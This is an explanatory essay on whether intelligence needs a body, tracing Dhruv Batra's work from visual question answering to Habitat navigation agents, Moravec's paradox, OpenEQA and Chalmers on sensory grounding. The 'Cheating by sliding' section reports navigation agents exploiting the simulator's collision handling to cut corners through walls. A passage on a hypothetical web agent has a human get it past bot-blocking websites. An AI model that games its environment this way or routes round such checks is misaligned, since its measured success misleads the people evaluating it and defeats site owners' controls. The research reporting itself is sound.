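# Dhruv Batra on whether general intelligence needs a body

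## The embodiment hypothesis and Moravec's paradox

Dhruv Batra is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and robotics. According to his CV, he became an associate professor at Georgia Tech in 2019 and led the Embodied AI team at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, from 2021. Embodied AI is research on agents that perceive and act in a physical or simulated 3D world. In 2024 Batra joined Yutori, a start-up. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutori builds AI agents to use the web on people's behalf. AI Engineer's *Dhruv Batra*, a 2026 conference biography, lists him as the company's chief scientist.

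Batra's career touches both sides of the old question of whether general intelligence needs a body. He discussed the question in a 2023 TWIML AI podcast interview, *Building Maps and Spatial Awareness in Blind AI Agents with Dhruv Batra*, which also covered the embodiment hypothesis, an idea from developmental psychology.

### What babies learn by moving

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), psychologist Linda Smith and computer scientist Michael Gasser defined the embodiment hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with an environment, as a result of sensorimotor activity, which joins sensing to movement. They argued against older theories that treated intelligence as reasoning with symbols and paid little attention to the body.

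One of Smith and Gasser's examples concerns transparent objects, which confuse babies. In a test devised by Adele Diamond, a toy sits under a box with an opening on one side. Nine-month-olds do better when the box is opaque. When it is transparent, they reach straight for the toy, hit the surface and fail to look for the opening. Smith and two colleagues gave eight-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home, with no instructions to the parents, and ran Diamond's test a month later. The babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening, while the others failed to find it. Smith and Gasser's explanation is that handling the transparent buckets taught the babies which faint visual cues go with a solid surface.

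Movement itself seems to matter. Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy at one spot reach there again even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. They stop making this error around the time they begin to crawl, and when researchers put younger babies in wheeled walkers, the error disappeared earlier.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between crawling and intelligence. They show that acting on the world changes what a baby understands, but they don't rule out other ways of reaching the same understanding. Smith and Gasser themselves cite blind children, who form comparable spatial concepts through their other senses.

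The same account extends to language. The word "dog" doesn't sound like a dog, so a child has to learn what it refers to. Grounding is the link between words or symbols and the perceptions and actions they are about. Smith and Gasser describe a parent showing a child a toy tape measure and stretching out the word "pull" for as long as the tape is moving. The child hears the word while seeing the motion and can connect the two. Once children have language, they can also learn about things they have never encountered from what other people say. Smith and Gasser thought such knowledge might lack the richness of direct experience, but they counted it as a real gain.

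Scholars disagree about whether a system could get all its grounding from text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it could not, because manipulating symbols never connects them to the things they stand for. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have since argued that a language model's internal states can refer to things beyond language.

### Three claims about bodies

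"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things. The developmental claim is that intelligence can arise only through a physical body. The weaker interaction claim is that intelligence needs action and feedback, which a simulated or digital world could supply. The definitional claim is that the word "general" covers physical competence, so a system without it is not generally intelligent, no matter how it arose or how well it reasons.

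Smith and Gasser's definition does not fit neatly into any of these. It refers to "an environment" without requiring a physical one, but they drew their lessons mainly from babies and held that growing up in a physical and social world is crucial to humans' flexible intelligence.

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes an imaginary language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own software tools. Its task is to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It offers code fixes or data processing for sale, sees which work pays best, and shifts its effort accordingly. This agent meets all the requirements of the interaction claim. It could not pick up a cup, so it is not general under the definitional claim. If it is intelligent at all, the developmental claim is false.

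The case is less clear-cut than it looks because the agent relies on a person's body at several points. A cooperative human moves the money, passes identity checks and gets the agent past websites that block bots. The agent also learned its language from people who had bodies, so a defender of the developmental claim could say that it still has bodily experience, though second-hand.

Ma and Narayanan support the example with a more general argument. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text from its statistics. The other three need grounding, and causal understanding also needs a loop of action and feedback, but in their view a consistent digital environment can provide both. Their evidence that learning does not require a body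 includes programs that taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error.

This is a reasonable case against the developmental claim, but Ma and Narayanan make two concessions. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build, and they allow that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. They offer much less against the definitional claim. Their view that physical intuition is not part of intelligence follows from their definition of intelligence as mastery of whatever environment the agent is in.

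Someone who starts from a different definition will not be persuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes a narrow sense of cognition, which is central processing apart from sensing and motor control, from a broad sense that includes perception and movement. Much of the disagreement over the word "general" is about which of these to measure.

### Moravec's paradox

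The best-known reason for taking the physical side of intelligence seriously comes from robotics, and Batra is among the many AI researchers who have cited it. By the mid-1960s computers could prove theorems and play good checkers, but robots lagged behind. In *Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1984) described the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that moved one metre, then computed for fifteen minutes before moving again. It took about five hours to cross a large room.

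Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, generalised from such experiences in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His observation, known as Moravec's paradox, was that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Because everyone has these skills, nobody is impressed by them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, which is why they think it is hard and why a machine does not have to be very good at it to compete with them.

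Moravec also tried to measure the gap. He treated the visual cortex as equivalent to a thousand layers of retina-like circuitry handling ten images a second, which gives 10,000 retinal operations a second. A typical computer of 1984 needed about two minutes for one such operation. He estimated that computers would need to be 100,000 times more powerful to match human vision and a million times more powerful to match the whole brain. (He used 3 million operations an hour, but 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour, so both factors should be about twelve times larger.) He assumed that the computing power available to AI would grow a thousandfold per decade from then on, and so expected human equivalence in twenty years. It had not arrived by 2004, and correcting the error would have added less than four years to the forecast.

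Moravec's paradox concerns how hard a skill is to build, which doesn't show that a mind must have that skill or acquire its other abilities through it. Moravec called working upwards from mobile robots "the surest bet" because evolution had already taken an incremental route to intelligence, but he thought that starting from reasoning programs might also succeed and that the two efforts would probably meet in the middle. In *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1990), he likewise called mobile robots "one of the best ways" to reach general AI. If anything, the evidence behind the paradox counts against the strong claim that intelligence must develop through a body, because programs without bodies were already proving theorems.

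Moravec does make one stronger claim in *Mind Children*, that human reasoning is "effective only because" much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. A list of which tasks are easy and hard for computers cannot establish that dependence.

The paradox gives more support to the definitional claim. If perception and movement are the greater feats, then a test of general intelligence that omits them omits a great deal. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the same evolutionary story to argue that human intelligence is specialised. On this view, people adapt superbly to the kinds of tasks that mattered for survival and poorly to others, as their weakness at chess shows, so a list of human abilities is a doubtful standard of generality.

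### Is the paradox true?

In January 2026, AI as Normal Technology published *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in which Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox itself. Narayanan is a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and is not the Narayanan in the web-agent example.

His main objection is about sampling. He wrote that nobody had tested the paradox by taking a fair sample of tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead recall the tasks that interest them. Nobody discusses the countless tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and serious researchers mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices. Without these two groups, the remaining tasks will show a strong negative correlation, whatever the truth about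 tasks in general. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reached a milder conclusion, that human and machine difficulty do not match very well but are not opposites.

A defender can point to one large sample of tasks that AI researchers did not choose. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, took more than 19,000 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations and had three AI models score them on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unspoken know-how the task requires, and whether the brain has an algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. This answers only part of the objection, because the scores are AI models' judgements on factors drawn from the theory,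 and the study did not test machines doing the work.

Measurements on computer tasks support Narayanan on the main point. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares the estimated time people would need with the average scores of five AI models. Of the tasks estimated to take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the models, compared with 44.4% of tasks under half an hour. Tasks that are harder for people therefore tend to be harder for the models too, which is the reverse of what the simple form of the paradox predicts.

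Yet only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for the models, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to the demands of perception and interaction. This looks like a remnant of Moravec's observation, even though the tasks are done on a screen and don't require a body. The percentages for this group are all multiples of one ninth, so it may contain very few tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, similarly reports that people cope with small changes in an interface, while agents struggle with dense layouts and may click the button next to the right one.

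Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked only in narrow domains with fully specified rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which believers in the paradox count as hard for machines. Narayanan suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the other skills.

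Moravec (1991) had conceded part of this in *The Universal Robot*, where he limited the computer's parity with people to "very narrow areas of rational thought" and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The broader slogan, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, is less defensible than his own claim.

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gives a more developed defence in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil agrees that Moravec's explanation is inadequate, because basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil proposes that a skill is hard to automate if it is old and being better at it brought a large reproductive advantage. Such skills vary little from person to person, which is why they look easy.

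Erdil also gives a different account of what evolution contributed. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, so genes cannot store a billion years of experience as finished knowledge. They can specify the brain's architecture and how it learns, but each person has to acquire the knowledge itself within a lifetime, which fits the example of the babies and their buckets.

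The last objection is that the paradox predicts poorly. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The underlying ideas largely existed before *Mind Children* appeared, but researchers lacked the use of graphics processors. Narayanan warns that robotics could see a similar breakthrough, and that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who assumes it won't.

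A defender can fairly reply that the paradox is better at predicting the order in which tasks are automated than the dates. Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but, by Erdil's account, matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s. In December 2024 he predicted that mathematics, research and software engineering would be automated before plumbing, surgery and car repair. So far that order has held. In September 2026, Newman (2026) observed in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all visible AI progress was in work done inside a computer, while robots remained mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos.

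However, we can't tell from the order alone what caused it. Software is new in evolutionary terms, but it also comes with abundant data and quick feedback, and Narayanan suspects that machine reasoning is limited by the feedback available. Erdil also gives data a large role. Object recognition is an ancient skill, but photographs are plentiful, and machines learned to recognize objects well before they could reliably handle them. This suggests that the supply of data explains a good part of what Moravec attributed to evolution.

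## 2015 to 2022: from labelled images to agents that act in simulation

### Answering without looking

Batra's work in the mid-2010s also relied on plentiful photographs. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which Batra co-wrote with six others, proposed the task of visual question answering. A system receives a photograph and a question about it, and usually has to reply in a word or two. Online workers wrote three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs, with instructions to stump an imaginary "smart robot" that could name every object in the scene. Ten other workers answered each question, and a system's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it.

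The best system scored 57.75%, compared with 83.30% for people. But a version that received only the question scored 50.39%, so the photograph added about seven points. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that the text-only systems exploited regularities in the questions. They could answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without an image, because that is usually right. A system that relies on such a regularity, known as a language prior, will also answer "yellow" when the banana is green.

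In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot, Batra and colleagues then looked at how common these priors were. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because people had written the questions while looking at the photograph and rarely asked about things that weren't there.

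Their remedy was to pair the photographs. Workers saw a question, its original answer and 24 similar photographs, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A system that ignores the image gives the same reply to both photographs and must get one wrong. When Goyal and colleagues tested existing systems on the balanced data, the best one fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and a question-only system fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. (Bananas themselves often escaped the treatment. Workers found no suitable partner for 22% of questions, and Goyal and colleagues' example of a hard case was finding a banana that isn't yellow.)

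After retraining on the balanced data, the best system recovered to 59.14%, but Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, doubted that it had learned to use the images. The training and test questions still had similar proportions of each answer, so memorising the common ones still helped. When they rearranged the data so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test, the same kind of system dropped from 59.71% to 36.33%. *RUBi* (2019), a later attempt to reduce these biases, gives the example of questions about the colour of bananas, where 80% of the training answers were "yellow" but most of the test answers were "green".

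All this shows that the systems linked words to images only weakly. It doesn't show that a body would have helped, since better data or a better design might have been enough. But Batra's group was already trying another approach.

### From "Internet AI" to "Embodied AI"

Batra explained the change of direction in a guest lecture at Georgia Tech in November 2019. The slides, Batra's *Habitat*, describe a move from "Internet AI" to "Embodied AI". Internet AI finds patterns in images, video and text that people have collected online. An embodied agent sees first-person video instead of photographs that somebody composed and chose to upload. It also controls its own data, because what it sees next depends on where it goes. Its rewards are sparse: a labelled photograph comes with the right answer, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives a reward, and it isn't told which actions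 earned it.

*Embodied AI* (2019), a student's notes on the lecture, quotes Batra as saying that this work would start making "deep inroads into computer vision" within five to ten years. His forecast is about a research field and does not settle whether intelligence requires a body.

The slides describe training in the real world as slow, dangerous, expensive, difficult to control and hard to reproduce. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) explains these problems. A real robot cannot learn faster than real time, and a badly trained one can hurt itself or somebody else. Rare situations are hard to stage, and another laboratory cannot recreate the same conditions. A simulator can run many copies of a building at once, much faster than real time, and a crash does no physical damage. The plan was to train agents in simulation and then transfer their skills to robots.

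*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017), an early example of the approach, moved the question-answering task into a simulated house. The agent starts at a random spot and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has one colour camera and can only move and turn. The car is probably out of view, so the agent has to find its way to the garage before it can answer "orange". Here grounding means turning the question into a sequence of actions that leads to the car, rather than linking the word "car" to the right pixels.

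Das and colleagues opened with Smith and Gasser's definition of the embodiment hypothesis, but they did not restrict action to bodies. Their long-term goal included agents that help people by "executing API calls" (commands sent directly to other software) in a "virtual or embodied environment".

Putting agents in simulated houses did not get rid of language priors, so an agent that can explore may still give answers that don't depend on what it finds. Das and colleagues generated their questions automatically, partly to control the mix of answers, but *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found that systems given only the question beat or nearly matched the agents that explored. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) found the same problem on a newer test of this kind, where an agent scored 45.5% without reaching a single target and a blind control scored 45.4%.

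### Learning to reach a point

In point-goal navigation, an agent has to reach a given spot in an unfamiliar building. The task involves no language, so the agent can't guess from the wording. It became the main test for Habitat, a simulator that Batra's team at Facebook and Georgia Tech built with other researchers, using 3D scans of real buildings. Habitat could produce over 10,000 images a second on one graphics processor, while earlier indoor simulators typically produced tens or hundreds.

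In Savva and colleagues' version, the agent's body is an upright cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 0.2 metres across. The agent starts each trial at a random position, with no map and a target such as "five metres north, ten metres east". At every step it receives its exact position and heading from an idealised GPS and compass. In some experiments it also receives a colour image, a depth image showing the distance to each visible surface, or both. It can then move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. The trial succeeds if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 metres of the target, and it has at most 500 actions to do so.

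A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also accounts for the length of the route. A failed trial scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the distance the agent travelled. An agent that travels 12 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres therefore scores 0.83.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. If d is the walking distance left to the target, the reward for a step is

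d before the step − d after the step − 0.01,

with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. A forward step that brings the agent 0.25 metres closer earns 0.24, while a turn on the spot costs 0.01. This is not the sparse reward of the lecture. The simulator contains the full floor plan, so it can score every step, which an ordinary building cannot do. Simulation therefore removed one of the difficulties that Batra had used to distinguish embodied AI, at least during training.

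The classical alternative is SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds an explicit map from its sensors, works out where it is on the map and plans a route. An earlier study had trained learning agents for five million steps and found that SLAM did better. Savva and colleagues trained theirs for 75 million steps and got the opposite result. In one set of buildings, the learned agent with a depth camera succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 62% for SLAM. In a second set, with larger buildings, the figures were 69% and 47%. On validation trials, the learned agent caught up with SLAM after about 10 million steps in the first set and 30 million in the second, so the earlier study had stopped too soon. Savva and colleagues noted that they had compared one example of each approach and were not claiming that learning is inherently superior.

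Savva and colleagues also trained a blind agent, with the GPS and compass but no camera. It succeeded in 62% of trials in the first set of buildings, while an agent with a colour camera succeeded in only 64%. Adding images had barely raised the score, as with the questions about photographs. They suspected that colour images led agents to memorise how the training houses looked.

More training changed that. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) spread the work across 64 graphics processors. Each one ran its own simulations, calculated an update to its copy of the network, and averaged that update with those from the other processors. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so once most processors had finished collecting experience, the rest stopped early. In under three days the agent took 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years of experience at one step per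 second.

One of the resulting agents reached the target in 99.9% of validation trials. The agent with the most efficient routes succeeded in 99.7% of validation trials and 98.0% of test trials, and its test SPL was 0.948, close to that of a program that had the floor plan. An agent with a colour camera instead of a depth camera still succeeded in 97.7% of test trials. Wijmans and colleagues suggested that the agents had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out. Some of what the agents learned also carried over to other tasks, such as exploring as much of a building as possible.

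The result depended heavily on the idealised GPS and compass. Without them, an agent with a colour camera reached an SPL of only 0.15 after the same 2.5 billion steps. The agents had become very good at getting around obstacles to a known point, but keeping track of their own position from images was still an unsolved problem.

### Cheating by sliding

Near-perfect navigation in a simulator is useful for robotics only if the simulator resembles the world in relevant ways. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) with a small wheeled robot in a laboratory room. They set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine trained agents over the same routes in the room and in the simulator. The real-world half of the 810 runs took about 40 hours.

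Under the settings of Habitat's 2019 competition, the agents' success rates in simulation and on the robot had a correlation of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation for SPL was 0.603.

Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent hit a wall at an angle, the simulator let it slide along the surface, as video games do to make movement smooth for players. The agents learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles and sliding round them. Because Habitat measured each step as a straight line, some recorded paths ran through walls and were shorter than the shortest legal route. Sliding fails on the real robot because it stops when it touches something.

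Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the test simulator and tried different amounts of random error in the agent's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL.

These improved figures probably overstate somewhat how well the simulator predicts real performance, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents and the same room on which they reported the correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, adds that this kind of correlation can be unstable when the systems perform similarly in reality, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. After the fix, the simulator still put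 five of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, down from nine.

The study was about testing agents in simulation, and a simulator that is better for comparing agents is not necessarily better for training them. Among the agents that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding enabled and perfect movement did best on the real robot, with an SPL of 0.61. Two trained without sliding and with realistic movement errors scored 0.33 and 0.44.

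The sliding episode bears on the question of bodies because it shows how much a detail of physical contact can matter. The agents had learned to act well in a simulated world where walls worked differently from real ones.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

According to the student's notes, Batra told the class that roboticists were uncomfortable with these agents because "we don't build any map of the house". *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), with Batra as the last-named author, examines the agents' memories to learn how they navigate. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and prompted Batra's interview with TWIML AI.

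To rule out other explanations, such as following landmarks, they gave the agent no camera, hearing or sense of touch. It receives only the target's coordinates and its own movement, which the system adds up into an exact position and heading relative to the start. Its memory is a general-purpose neural network with no built-in map, and it is rewarded for getting closer to the target and reaching it. The body is again a cylinder in scanned houses, with the same four actions but a limit of 2,000 steps.

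The blind agent reached the target in 95.1% of trials in buildings it had not trained in. It arrived about as often as an agent with a depth camera but took longer routes, so its SPL was 62.9 out of 100, compared with 83.0. Wijmans and colleagues also wrote a simple program that headed for the target and followed any wall it hit. The program always reached the target, but its SPL was only 46, even though they supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

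Memory accounts for much of this. Agents without it almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agent spends most of its time near walls, and it has learned to detect collisions without a collision sensor, presumably from forward moves that cover too little distance. A simple classifier using 10 of the memory's 3,072 units could tell with 96% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision.

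An agent could follow walls and remember bumps without a map. Stronger evidence of a map comes from a memory transplant. After the first agent finishes its journey, a second blind agent starts from the same place with the same target and the first agent's final memory loaded into its network. The second agent trained in other buildings, so any information it has about this one comes from the transplant.

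The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0, about the same as the best agents with cameras. It skipped the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never been. The memory was just as useful for the journey back, which suggests that it was more than a list of moves.

The improvement from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates what the memory contributed. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored roughly 72, which was already better than the first agent and about 13 points below the agent with the transplanted memory. So 13 points is the fairer estimate. In another control, the transplanted memory came from an untrained network that had followed the first agent's path. It was no better than an empty memory, so the first agent had learned to record useful information.

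Wijmans and colleagues also tried to read the map directly by training a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The plan showed where it was possible to walk, and covered only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true floor space overlapped by the total area that either covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained network. The maps were rough, and some of their content came from patterns the decoder had learned about buildings. For example, when the agent had travelled along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

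The memory is also selective. When another network reconstructed the agent's path from this memory, it made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves. The agent seems to keep mainly what helps it reach the target.

Like them, I think this is most naturally read as an "existence proof" that a system can develop a spatial representation just by learning to reach places.

Nobody gave the network a map, a map-making component or a reward for mapping. Acting can therefore be enough for a map to form, but it doesn't guarantee one. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a map in agents with depth cameras, which had more information than the blind ones. They suspect that a camera allows easier solutions that don't need a map.

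The experiment is much weaker evidence about bodies. The cylinder has no limbs or sense of touch, and it moves without error. It mainly contributes a position and a width that determines which gaps it can fit through. It also receives exact readings of its position, which animals have to work out for themselves. The experiment therefore fits better with the weaker claim that intelligence needs some world to act in than with the claim that it needs a physical body.

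The experiment also doesn't show that acting is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to train a similar network on recordings of another agent's journeys, without letting it choose any moves, and see whether a map still appeared. Wijmans and colleagues cite earlier studies that come close to this test. Researchers trained similar networks directly to track position from movement, with no destination to reach, and the networks developed representations resembling the grid cells that animals use to navigate. Those networks still learned from movement through space, unlike the language models of the following years, which learned from text.

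## 2023 to 2024: language models and the case for learning from text

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text. By 2023 they could do well on law exams without ever having moved through physical space. Anyone who thought that intelligence grows out of sensing and acting had to explain how the models did this.

### "Where are the robots?"

In March 2023, Batra and two colleagues, Akshara Rai and Franziska Meier, wrote *Robots that learn from videos of human activities and simulated interactions* for Meta AI. They observed that in science fiction, robots did the dull work and people made the art, whereas real AI was getting good at creative tasks. They asked, "But where are the robots?" and called this gap Moravec's paradox.

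They reported some progress of their own in getting Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, to tidy a home. Spot went to a place such as a kitchen counter, whose approximate location it had in advance, found an object, picked it up, carried it to where it belonged and started again. One part of the software supplied the basic skills of navigating, picking and placing, another chose which skill to use, and a third adjusted the skills when the robot encountered something unlike its training. All the training took place in the Habitat simulator, using scans of 1,000 homes.

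The robot succeeded in 59 of 60 trials in a furnished apartment and a university laboratory, even though people sometimes blocked its path. A more traditional system, which planned its tasks and movements explicitly, succeeded in 73% of trials because it could not recover from unexpected events.

After the trouble with sliding along walls, the team made the simulator less realistic. The simulated Spot jumps straight to its next position instead of walking, and an object attaches itself to the arm once the gripper is close enough and the object is in view. The networks learned where to go and what to do there, and on the real robot Boston Dynamics' controllers turned those decisions into movements of the legs and arm.

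The result doesn't address much of what Moravec considered hard, because the manufacturer's engineers had already solved balance and walking. The learned system did have to find its way around unfamiliar rooms and recover from failed grasps, which Moravec would also have counted as hard. But it learned to do both before it had a physical body, which fits the interaction claim better than the developmental one.

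The same post announced VC-1, a vision network that the team called an "artificial visual cortex". It learned from more than 4,000 hours of video, mostly from cameras that people wore while they cooked, cleaned or did other everyday activities. Meta tested it on 17 simulated tasks, including walking, navigation and handling objects. On every task, a controller that started with VC-1 did at least as well as one that learned to see from scratch. A machine can therefore learn a good deal about seeing from people's movements. The controllers still had to learn what to do, though, from demonstrations or by trial and error. The team had not yet combined VC-1 with the tidying robot.

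### Who said that AI needs a body?

Batra's TWIML AI interview followed in May 2023, but the published notes don't give his answer on whether intelligence needs a body.

In Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?*, an article about Meta's simulation research, Rai said that AI systems without a physical embodiment "can never be truly intelligent". The headline attributes this view to "Meta researchers", but Rai is the only one who states it in the article, and Batra does not appear there. Her reason was that fully comprehending the world requires interacting with it and observing the outcomes. An agent in Habitat also does both, so Rai would need a further reason to insist on a physical body.

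Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argued in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, requires embodiment. They added that a system without a body would not convince anyone that it was AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people have to judge for themselves, and Tan and Jaiswal thought success in the real world would be the evidence that persuaded them. This second argument is about how people would recognise AGI, so it could be right even if a bodiless system were just as intelligent.

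In a December 2023 interview with TechCrunch, which OODA Loop excerpted, Batra described two roles for generative AI in robotics, one of which was to produce images, video and 3D scenes for robots to train in, because real-world experience is scarce. He called these "learned simulators" and said that robotics research "simply cannot scale without training and testing in simulation".

The other role was to help robots learn without human labels. A robot would predict its sensors' next readings, compare the prediction with the actual readings, and use the difference to improve. Batra was proposing to apply to a robot's senses a method that had worked for language models, which learn in much the same way by predicting the next piece of text and checking it against the real one.

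He was also optimistic about humanoid robots, because people have designed their surroundings for human bodies. But according to a summary on Best of AI, he thought true general-purpose robots were at least thirty years away, and did not expect home robots other than vacuum cleaners to become widespread within a decade. He also advised scepticism towards claims that AGI was imminent. Slow progress in robotics supports that scepticism only if general intelligence includes the ability to do physical work.

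### Asking models about real rooms

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) updated embodied question answering for the new models. Batra was one of its 24 authors. People watched video tours of more than 180 homes, offices and other indoor spaces, and wrote questions someone might ask a household robot or a pair of smart glasses, such as "Where did I leave my paper bag?" After checking, 1,636 questions remained.

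In the memory version of the test, a system answers from a recorded tour, much as smart glasses might answer from a recording of what their wearer saw. In the exploration version, it starts somewhere in a scanned building and has to gather the information itself. Batra later explained on the podcast Chain of Thought that his team at Meta worked on both glasses and robots because both have to understand the world from a first-person camera.

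Answers can take any form, so Majumdar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to compare each one with a person's answer and give it a mark from 1 to 5. A system's score is the average of

(mark − 1) / 4 × 100%,

so a wrong answer earns nothing and a mark of 3 earns 50%. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.909 with those of human evaluators, who agreed with one another only slightly better.

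| | Memory | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4V, which takes images directly | 49.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 with written captions of the images | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 with a list of objects and their positions (ConceptGraphs) | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4 with the question only | 33.5 | 35.5 |

The bottom row shows the familiar language prior, with a model that never sees the building scoring about a third by knowing what buildings are usually like. In the memory version, images raised that score by about 16 points, while people scored 53 points above it. The gain from images is approximate because Majumdar and colleagues ran GPT-4V on only 500 of the questions. Images hardly helped with questions about spatial relations. Meta AI's post announcing the test, *OpenEQA* (2024), gives the example of someone watching television on the living-room couch who asks which room is directly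 behind them. The models guessed more or less at random.

Meta AI presented this as another case of Moravec's paradox, and as the difference between "word models" and "world models", a contrast it credited to the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. I think the result is narrower than that. In the exploration version, a fixed program moved the camera around the building without regard to the question, and the model answered from the recording, so the test did not measure how well the models could explore. The models lacked the ability to work out a layout from pictures, and more or better visual training might supply that without a body.

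Some of the middle scores also depend heavily on guessing. When a system with visual information declined to answer, Majumdar and colleagues substituted the guess of the model that received no visual information. The GPT-4 systems with captions or object lists declined up to 55% of the time. GPT-4V declined at most 12% of the time, so its score comes mostly from its own answers.

Later models have closed much of the gap in the memory version. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 76.8, ten points below people. Gemini is a general-purpose model that did not learn by steering a robot. Progress in the exploration version has been slower. The best score on Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on A-EQA 1.0 (test)* was 58.3 in April 2026, from MetaNav. That leaderboard doesn't include the Gemini models,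 so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from exploring and how much from using older models.

### Thinking without senses

The success of language models encouraged the opposite view, which Ma and Narayanan call functionalism. On this view, intelligence is complex information processing, regardless of what does the processing or what the symbols refer to.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for part of this view in a lecture in January 2023. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) opposes the argument that language models do not genuinely think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He finds versions of this worry in Bender and Koller's work and in a 2022 essay in which the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the models' common sense is "skin deep". Chalmers mainly disputes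 the claim that genuine thought requires senses.

Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body, and has no mental imagery. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so he looks for one.

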